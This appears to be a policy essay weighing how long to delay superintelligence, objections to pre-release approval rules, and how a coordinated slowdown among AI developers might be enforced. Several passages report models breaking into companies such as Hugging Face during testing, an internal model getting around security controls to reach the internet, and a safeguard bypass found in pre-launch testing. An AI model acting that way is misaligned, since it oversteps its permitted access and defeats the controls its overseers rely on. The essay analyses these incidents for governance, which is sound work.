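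He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live for about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching immediately and never, launching immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of extinction was below 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

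The 97% is a break-even point for average lifespan, and few people would take such a gamble. Bostrom himself notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. People can also wait for the odds to improve, which the first calculation ignores. His next one, which resembles the worked example, finds the delay that gives people the longest lives on average:

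| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay depends considerably on people's preferences. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the benefits of a very long life shrink, and the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If superintelligence would also make life twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

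Bostrom favors developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. Whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause before launch in this scenario is 1.3 years.

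This advice depends on the system doing no harm while researchers study it. Bostrom assumes the danger from the system itself comes at launch, but the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. If a superintelligent system could escape during testing, much of the risk would come before his pause began. Building it more slowly would then be worth more than he calculates.

He also shows why a fixed delay is worse than one that responds to evidence. When he adds safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail, the average launch comes two years sooner in one scenario and nearly two years later in another. People are better off in both scenarios because the system launches early if it passes and is delayed if it fails.

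### Lives lost during a delay

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could have saved them, each year of delay would mean about 62 million preventable deaths. This argument resembles the complaint that slow drug approval causes deaths nobody sees, but on a much larger scale.

The number of deaths also gives a rough test of when a delay would be worth it. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of more than about 0.075 points would be enough.

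Bostrom's formula makes delay look more harmful than this. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate. Most people alive today are not old, so far fewer of them will die during a short delay than a constant rate implies. In the worked example, with a 10% risk and a k of 0.2, the best delay is zero if the death rate is 2.5% a year, but nearly five years if it is 0.75%.

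Slowing AI could delay cures even though new medicines take years to test. If every cure needs eight years of trials, discovering it a year later still means that patients get it a year later. The common objection that AI would not save many people soon anyway works only if trial capacity is the bottleneck. If AI is already proposing more drugs than hospitals can test, a better model adds to the queue without saving anyone sooner.

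A better reply is that scientists could continue medical research during a slowdown, using existing models or specialised ones for biology. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing might come from less capable AI or from ordinary research, and that it could then make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence. But if only superintelligence could find the cures, people would die because of the delay.

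A delay would also affect people unequally. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill might not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would and would benefit from the safer launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date. Many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents.

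The case for delay depends on the extra time making AI safer. In Bostrom's table, a risk that falls by only 1% a year justifies no delay, even when it starts at 50%. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need to show that researchers would use the time to reduce the risk, and opponents need to do more than count the deaths that would occur during a delay.

### People who have not been born

The largest disagreement is about whether to count future generations. A few years' delay would hardly change how many people ever live, but extinction would prevent all later lives. For someone who wants humanity to have the best chance of a long future, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity first.

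Binder (2021) compared these two dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The result depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. The table reuses the worked example, with a 10% initial risk and a k of 0.2, and changes only the loss from a year's delay.

| What a year's delay costs | Best delay | Risk at launch |
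|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive (Bostrom's constant death rate) | None | 10% |
| 0.75% of people now alive (the actual death rate) | Nearly 5 years | 3.8% |
| A 1% chance that something else destroys humanity | 3.5 years | 5% |
| A 0.1% chance that something else destroys humanity | 15 years | 0.5% |

So two people can agree completely about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety research is going, yet one can want to launch today while the other wants to wait 15 years. Bostrom has taken both views. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and future people counted.

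His newer paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drew strong objections. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called its acceleration of AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader commenting online argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The reader also imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, although nobody now alive would lose a day of life.

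Another reader replied that people say they care about the distant future but seldom act as if they do. They save little and have fewer children, and governments have done too little to stop emissions from rising. In one survey, people asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people could be one part of a more complicated view, and that he was not claiming they are all that matters.

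Even a modest concern for future people noticeably lengthens the best delay. Suppose someone thinks that losing all future generations would be only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. V then doubles, and the best delay in the example increases by three and a half years. With the actual death rate, it rises from nearly five years to more than eight. Giving future people no weight is an extreme position, and so is giving them so much that millions of deaths during a delay hardly matter.

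Future generations may also count for less if humanity probably won't last long. Harris (2023), in *Summary: High risk, low reward*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's challenge to the idea that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe in this one would save far less than millions of years of civilisation. Anyone who thinks the danger is high now but still gives the distant future enormous weight must believe the danger will later fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies buy more safety is one reason to believe it. If they are right, faster growth is less dangerous than it looks, but avoiding a catastrophe in the next few decades is also worth much more.

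## What do developers object to in approval rules, and what are the replies?

Requiring official approval before release would normally delay a model by weeks or months, while the slowdowns that economists consider last years. Most leading developers now accept that outsiders should test their most capable models. They disagree about whether officials should be able to block a release, and several have changed their minds.

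### From SB 1047 to the manifestos of 2026

Developers first had to take sides over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

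OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. Kwon said it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules belonged in federal law. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. Meta warned that the bill would discourage open-weight releases and relied on standards that did not exist. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it.

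Anthropic first offered to support the bill only if legislators removed much of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August 2024 Amodei, who now says he had "mixed feelings" about the bill, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Two years later, Anthropic was asking for governments to have the power to block dangerous models before they caused harm.

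In 2023, Sam Altman proposed a licence for the most capable AI systems. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press. Most of his answer was about access to data, chips and data centres, which a safety test would not restrict. He told another senator that self-regulation was not enough, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that a different party was in power by then.

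*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Altman urged legislators to reject approvals before release and pay for government testing instead. By September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, was calling for compulsory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Citing the recent jump in capabilities, he endorsed four California bills, including some OpenAI had previously declined to support. OpenAI also backed a measure requiring independent safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

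Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia made the opposing case in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia mainly fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

| | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman proposed a licence, but the company later opposed SB 1047 | Altman called prior approval "disastrous" | Wants compulsory federal tests, but its June blueprint ruled out a power to block |
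| Anthropic | Asked for a weaker SB 1047, then gave it cautious support | Supported transparency laws | Wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous releases |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Zuckerberg became more cautious about open-weight releases | Opposes even a month's delay, but offers the government early versions of its models |

### Delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the fullest version of the complaint about delay. It was written after Kevin Hassett said that developers should have to prove their models safe, as drugmakers do. The paper argues that a late drug harms the patients who need it, while a late general-purpose model holds back hospitals, fraud investigators and software engineers all at once. It adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.

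The comparison is a good reason not to copy the FDA's timetable. A ten-month review would use up most or all of such a model's life, while a one-month review would use up 7 to 10% of it. Customers could keep using the previous model during the review, so the loss would be only the difference between the two models.

Suppose, using invented figures, that existing models bring the economy $1 trillion a year in benefits and a new one would raise this to $1.2 trillion. A month's delay would cost about $17 billion rather than $100 billion, because people would still have the old model. If the worst outcome would do $10 trillion of damage, a month of testing would have to cut the chance of it by more than about 0.17 percentage points to be worthwhile. A critic could reasonably doubt that it would achieve that much. The delay would also cost more if it held back income the developer needed to train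 its next model.

Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns against taxes and regulation, cites the FDA's recent record as a reason not to regulate AI this way. In the Washington Examiner article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), he notes that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, although the number of drugs in testing had risen from about 11,000 to more than 14,000. This is weak evidence that the FDA is holding drugs back, because human trials take many years and a rise that began around 2022 would not yet have produced many approvals.

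In 2025, Altman used Europe as his example, telling the Senate that OpenAI had a running joke about announcing great new products that were "not available in the EU" because of the long process before a model could be released there. But the EU has never required official approval for general-purpose models, and its AI Act did not apply to them until three months after he spoke. Developers had delayed European launches largely because of privacy and competition law. His example still shows that companies hold products back when they are unsure what the law requires, which is an argument for clear tests and deadlines.

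Zuckerberg has the most useful suggestion for reducing the delay. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he proposes that developers give the government intermediate versions of a model during training. Officials could then start looking for dangers, and engineers could start repairing critical software, months before release. He opposes a fixed review period and says that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign rivals. That objection applies even more to a slowdown. But he accepts that extra time may lead to safer solutions when American developers are further ahead.

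Access to early versions would let evaluators do most of their testing before the final version was ready. Evaluators would still have to test the final version, because a model can gain abilities late in training. But with most of the testing already done, an approval rule could add only days or weeks to a release if the regulator had enough staff.

### Rules written too early

Altman also told the Senate that he was nervous about setting standards too early, and Amodei used to oppose binding rules for a similar reason. Amodei relates the problem to two older ideas. One is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that officials often lack the information they need to make complicated economic decisions. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British academic David Collingridge, which is that a technology is easy to control when it is new, but people don't know its effects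 until it has become hard to control.

SB 1047 is a partial test, because legislators wrote it two years before the events of 2026. Its list of critical harms included mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. These closely match three of the four harms in Amodei's proposal, but the bill left out the fourth, automated AI research. Its damage thresholds were also so high that the 2026 break-ins would not have counted as critical harms.

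So legislators in 2024 could name most of the main dangers but could not have written good tests for them. The leading developers' models were not yet breaking into companies during evaluations, and few researchers had studied how often models notice they are being tested. In his veto message, Newsom raised a different problem, that a rule based on the size and cost of models might miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous, and give the public a false sense of security.

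Legislators can deal with much of this by naming the dangers in the statute and leaving the tests to an agency that can revise them. But this gives the agency more power, which strengthens the objection about political abuse. OpenAI's blueprint suggests giving CAISI, the government's testing centre, new duties only as it gains the staff and equipment to perform them.

Waiting also has risks, and OpenAI now gives them more weight. Lehane writes that no first step will be perfect but that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". His view is more convincing than Altman's 2025 view when applied to cyberattacks, because tests can already show a model breaking into a network. But early rules on loss of control could still force developers to spend most of their effort on tests that turn out not to matter.

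### Do the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a few companies in it, makes regulation serve its own interests. Critics often accuse AI developers of wanting this. When Anthropic published its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

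Rules usually burden small companies more than large ones because some of the costs are fixed. A large company can easily pay for lawyers, testers and auditors, while a small one may not be able to. Independent estimates of the cost of frontier rules are hard to find, but suppose compliance costs each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $20 billion AI research budget, 2% of a $1 billion budget and 20% of a $100 million budget.

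Whether approval rules would protect the leading developers depends on who has to comply. Anthropic's framework covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that only a small number of developers would qualify, and Anthropic is one of them. A start-up earning $50 million and spending $200 million on research would be exempt, even if it trained a model as capable as Claude. Lehane likewise wants requirements only for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories".

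As written, these proposals would give small competitors a slight cost advantage over the companies that support the proposals. The compute threshold does little to protect small companies, since training beyond 10^25 FLOP keeps getting cheaper. If Congress kept the compute threshold but removed the money threshold, the charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger. SB 1047 and the ARI proposal set their money thresholds at $100 million in training costs, so either could cover a well-funded start-up, for which 20% of its budget would be a serious burden.

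Even with the money thresholds, a growing company would face new costs just as it became a real competitor. It might also find that all the experienced evaluators already worked for its rivals. These obstacles need not keep newcomers out. In medicine, small biotechnology companies discover a large share of new drugs, although many then sell the drugs to a bigger company or get one to help pay for the late trials. AI start-ups could become just as dependent on large companies.

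Other parts of the developers' proposals deserve more suspicion than the thresholds. OpenAI's blueprint would stop federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI tested the largest developers first, a newer company could lose government customers while it waited.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its framework would require developers to watch for "distillation attacks" and would set up channels for reporting them. Axios reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on distillation because it helps Chinese developers build powerful open-weight models. Such controls might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Zuckerberg, whose company is trying to catch up, says developers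 should be free to train their models on anything they can observe.

Opponents of approval rules have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs AI models, so it gains when many companies build their own models. In July 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese open models. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) notes that this put him in conflict with two of his customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in start-ups that would benefit from free models and light rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first large donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state AI laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has less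 of a direct stake, but it opposes most licensing in any industry and depends on donors who tend to agree.

All of them stand to gain from the policy they prefer, so their motives don't show who is right. The positions they take against their own interest are more informative, such as Anthropic's proposal for penalties that rise with worldwide revenue.

### Open-weight models and start-ups

Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and others signed a letter in July 2026 against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that such models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers look for faults. OpenAI signed later. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reports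 that Anthropic did not sign, and describes the letter as an attempt to head off possible White House restrictions.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. A law requiring every developer to monitor users or obey recall orders would therefore effectively ban open-weight frontier models.

Most start-ups would not be affected directly, because they adapt models that others have trained. They would lose out only if the original developer stopped publishing weights. Lehane plays down the conflict by saying that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. That is probably true, but Axios reported that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026, so a rule for frontier models would have to deal with open weights too.

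Zuckerberg goes further and argues in Meta's essay that spreading powerful AI is itself the best protection. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity, because defenders would have the same tools as attackers and more computing power. As evidence, he says that companies dealing with security incidents, including Hugging Face, have used open models to repair vulnerabilities.

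Zuckerberg's analogy with opposing lawyers works only where defence can keep up with attack. Lawyers meet in the same courtroom at the same time, while a hacker needs only one weakness and can strike before a hospital has updated its software. The analogy is worse for biological weapons, since giving everyone an expert biologist would not provide them with vaccines. Zuckerberg treats biology separately, and would limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He would also change his approach if harmful cases began to appear, but the first case involving an engineered disease might already be catastrophic.

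Meta was less confident in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wanted to be careful about which models the company opened because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). On the day he published his 2026 essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026).

Zuckerberg now wants Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. So he accepts in principle that models should need approval before release, as long as the company runs the process. The directors would be a weak safeguard because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace them. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users do. This would protect people from surveillance, but it would also prevent Meta from noticing that someone was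 using the model to plan an attack.

A regulator could treat open-weight models fairly without exempting them. It could test them with the safeguards removed and ask for stronger evidence than for other models. A developer could also offer a model through its own servers for several months, then publish the weights if no serious problem appeared. Waiting would be slower than publishing the weights at once, but it would not affect most open models.

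### A veto in political hands

In September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor who has written a book on how companies govern themselves, used the remark to argue against a federal regulator in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He explains that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Congress can therefore no longer make an AI regulator independent just by declaring it so in a statute.

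Anthropic's suggestion that the agency should have to go to court would help here, because the president can dismiss the head of an agency but not a federal judge. It would not stop the president from telling the agency to ignore a dangerous model from a friendly company, but published test results would let outsiders see that this had happened.

Secrecy makes either kind of abuse easier. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks a civilian agency should do the testing and leave most of it unclassified, so that it doesn't turn into a licensing regime. Some work on weapons would still have to be secret.

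Gadinis would rather leave the government out of individual decisions. He wants an independent board to write standards and trained auditors to check that developers follow them, as in accounting. Accounting bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a board of full-time members without ties to their old firms replaced it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

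Accounting is a less reassuring example than he suggests. A government agency pressured the committee into becoming independent. US auditors also failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, and in 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect auditors. An audit can show that a developer broke the standard, but someone still needs the authority to stop the release. His proposal would reduce the government's influence over the tests, but he does not say who should have that authority.

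Critics also fear government control of speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a model is an information technology, so requiring approval looks like a "prior restraint", a restriction that blocks speech before it happens. American courts are especially hostile to such restrictions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to review films before their release only if the censor had to prove a film was unlawful and a court ruled quickly.

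The danger of censorship is real, since China's official tests check whether chatbots refuse politically forbidden questions. But a test of whether a model can break into a hospital network does not depend on the opinions it expresses, so confining the regulator to a short list of physical and digital harms would answer much of the objection. Even then, if judges treated AI models like films, they might reject a law that put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. They might accept one that required the government to make its case to a judge.

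Politics would affect model releases even without a formal veto, because the Trump administration influences them informally. The objection about politics is strongest against laws that let an official stop any model that seems too dangerous, with no evidence required and no judge involved.

### Is existing law enough?

Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes, and people can sue a company that carelessly harms them. Andreessen Horowitz therefore argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how models are developed. The open-weights letter similarly calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A major advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict which models will be dangerous.

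Liability law works well for ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the customer can sue, which gives the developer a reason to improve the chatbot. People can also sue over harms that no regulator has listed.

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harms that are larger than it can pay for. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is $1 billion a year on average. A developer with assets of $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its average liability is only $50 million a year. Society would benefit from eliminating the risk at any cost below $1 billion a year, but the developer would save money only if it could do so for less than $50 million. Richer developers have more to lose, so liability gives them a stronger reason to be careful than it gives start-ups. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but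 insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

Criminal law is also poorly suited to the 2026 break-ins. American computer crime law mostly covers people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and the developers had not intended their models to break in. Lehane wants a new duty to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model has bypassed during development or testing, which suggests that existing law does not deal with such cases adequately.

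Voluntary practice fills some of the gaps, but a company can stop when it becomes expensive. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had a month's access to unreleased models at four developers in spring 2026, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch. Microsoft's committee for sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to supply live facial recognition for police body cameras. Gadinis also describes how OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to check the chief executive's power, collapsed when it came into conflict with him.

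### Weighing the objections

How much each objection counts depends on the rule. In the table, a light design requires tests and published results, and the government acts only if something is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI propose different forms of this. A strict design bars a model from sale until an official approves it, as under the MONITOR Act. The objection ranked 1 counts most against that design.

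| Objection | Rank against a light design | Rank against a strict design |
|---|---|---|
| Officials could abuse their power | 4 | 1 |
| Useful models would arrive late | 6 | 2 |
| Open-weight developers could not comply | 5 | 3 |
| The rules would target the wrong risks | 1 | 4 |
| The rules would favour large companies | 2 | 5 |
| Existing law is enough | 3 | 6 |

The potential for abuse of power is the strongest objection to a strict design because it is the hardest problem to correct. Congress can shorten delays by hiring more testers and starting earlier, but it cannot choose who will be president in ten years. Delay is the next strongest objection because every developer would face it, including those with harmless models. The problem with open weights ranks below both because it affects fewer companies and partly reflects a real danger.

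A light design rarely delays anything, and open-weight developers can publish test results as easily as others. It is more likely to fail by producing reports on the wrong dangers, especially if the companies help to write the tests and choose their own evaluators. The objection that existing law is enough is also stronger against a light design, which adds less to what lawsuits and voluntary testing already achieve. It is the weakest of the six objections to a strict design, since neither a lawsuit nor a prosecution can stop a dangerous model before its release.

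## Could a slowdown be agreed and enforced?

A regulator can hold back one company's model whatever its competitors are doing. A slowdown is harder to arrange, because a developer that slows down gains little safety unless its rivals do too, and it needs some way to check that they have.

### What changes when rivals can check

Suppose two developers, A and B, choose each month whether to slow down or race. The numbers are illustrative, and each pair gives A's result first.

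| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does: 5 rather than 3 if B slows down, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies. In Grace's simplest game, each player did best by copying the other, so trustworthy information alone could have solved the problem. Here a developer does better by racing even when it knows its rival has slowed down, so it also has to lose something if it cheats.

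If the developers can check on each other, each can promise to slow down only for as long as the other does. Suppose they agree to do this for 24 months. If both keep their word, each gets 3 a month, or 72 in total. A developer that cheats from the start gets 5 a month until its rival finds out, and 1 a month once both are racing. If that takes three months, the cheat gets 36 in total. A cheat gets more than 72 only if it stays undetected for more than a year.

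A fixed end date weakens the agreement, because a developer has less to lose as the date approaches. If cheating takes three months to discover, a developer gains by cheating during the last six months. Each developer would expect the other to do this and might cheat earlier to get in first. The calculation also depends on the honest developer being able to start racing again and catch up. If three months of secret automated research could produce a permanent lead, inspectors would have to detect the preparations for it.

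### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that developers might be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

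The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

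The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or propose a speed, a trigger for slowing down or a body to decide. Mowshowitz defends this vagueness because it allowed people who disagree about whether to slow down now to sign the same statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, called the statement "softpedaling" and wanted it to mention an option to stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) raises the more practical problem that nobody knows what pacing means. Opponents can therefore attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual measure would deliver.

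Critics also ask why people who fear the race don't stop taking part in it. rahulxyz (2026) points out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models after their leaders called for a slower pace. A reader of Mowshowitz's post thought that letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, and doubted that this letter would persuade a government so reluctant to share control of important technology.

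A company can reasonably cite the prisoner's dilemma when asked to stop completely on its own, but it is a much weaker excuse for avoiding smaller measures, such as letting in outside evaluators or waiting a few weeks before using a new model for research. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

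### Companies that slowed down alone

OpenAI paused some of its training in July after its models broke into Hugging Face. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got around security controls to reach the internet. These delays gave OpenAI's engineers time to repair the controls. Rivals were more willing to follow OpenAI in disclosing break-ins than in pausing training. Anthropic reported its own break-ins but still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

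OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, was not a slowdown in development. It kept a faulty model from customers, but they waited only weeks for a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Google did not pause its releases, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted four new Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

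Anthropic made the most deliberate attempt to slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. According to Lotz, he stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

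Lifland and his colleagues estimated how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians from their model, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pre-training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
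| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates its effect, and he also values the 14-day wait as practice. Olle Häggström, who is much more critical, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing down to 50. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the 50 to 85. It supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days after each would add at most 84 days.

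Other companies have mostly responded with statements rather than action. Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

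### Would China carry on?

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. How much this objection matters depends on the size of the American lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months after an American pause began. The performance of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggests that the lead may be shorter on some tasks.

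Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped completely and the Chinese kept their present speed, the lead would disappear in six months. If the Americans went at half speed, it would last a year. If chip shortages also cut Chinese progress to half speed, the lead would stop shrinking. So the objection is strong against an American pause lasting years but weak against a delay of a few weeks.

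The United States can also try to slow China down. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and since 19 November it has required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such data centres to access Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls further, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

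But chip controls may make an agreement harder to reach. China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to be suspicious when a country that is ahead of them and restricting their supply of chips asks them to slow down. The United States could also use the controls to bargain, by offering to relax some of them in return for inspections. It would gain information but give up part of its protection against cheating.

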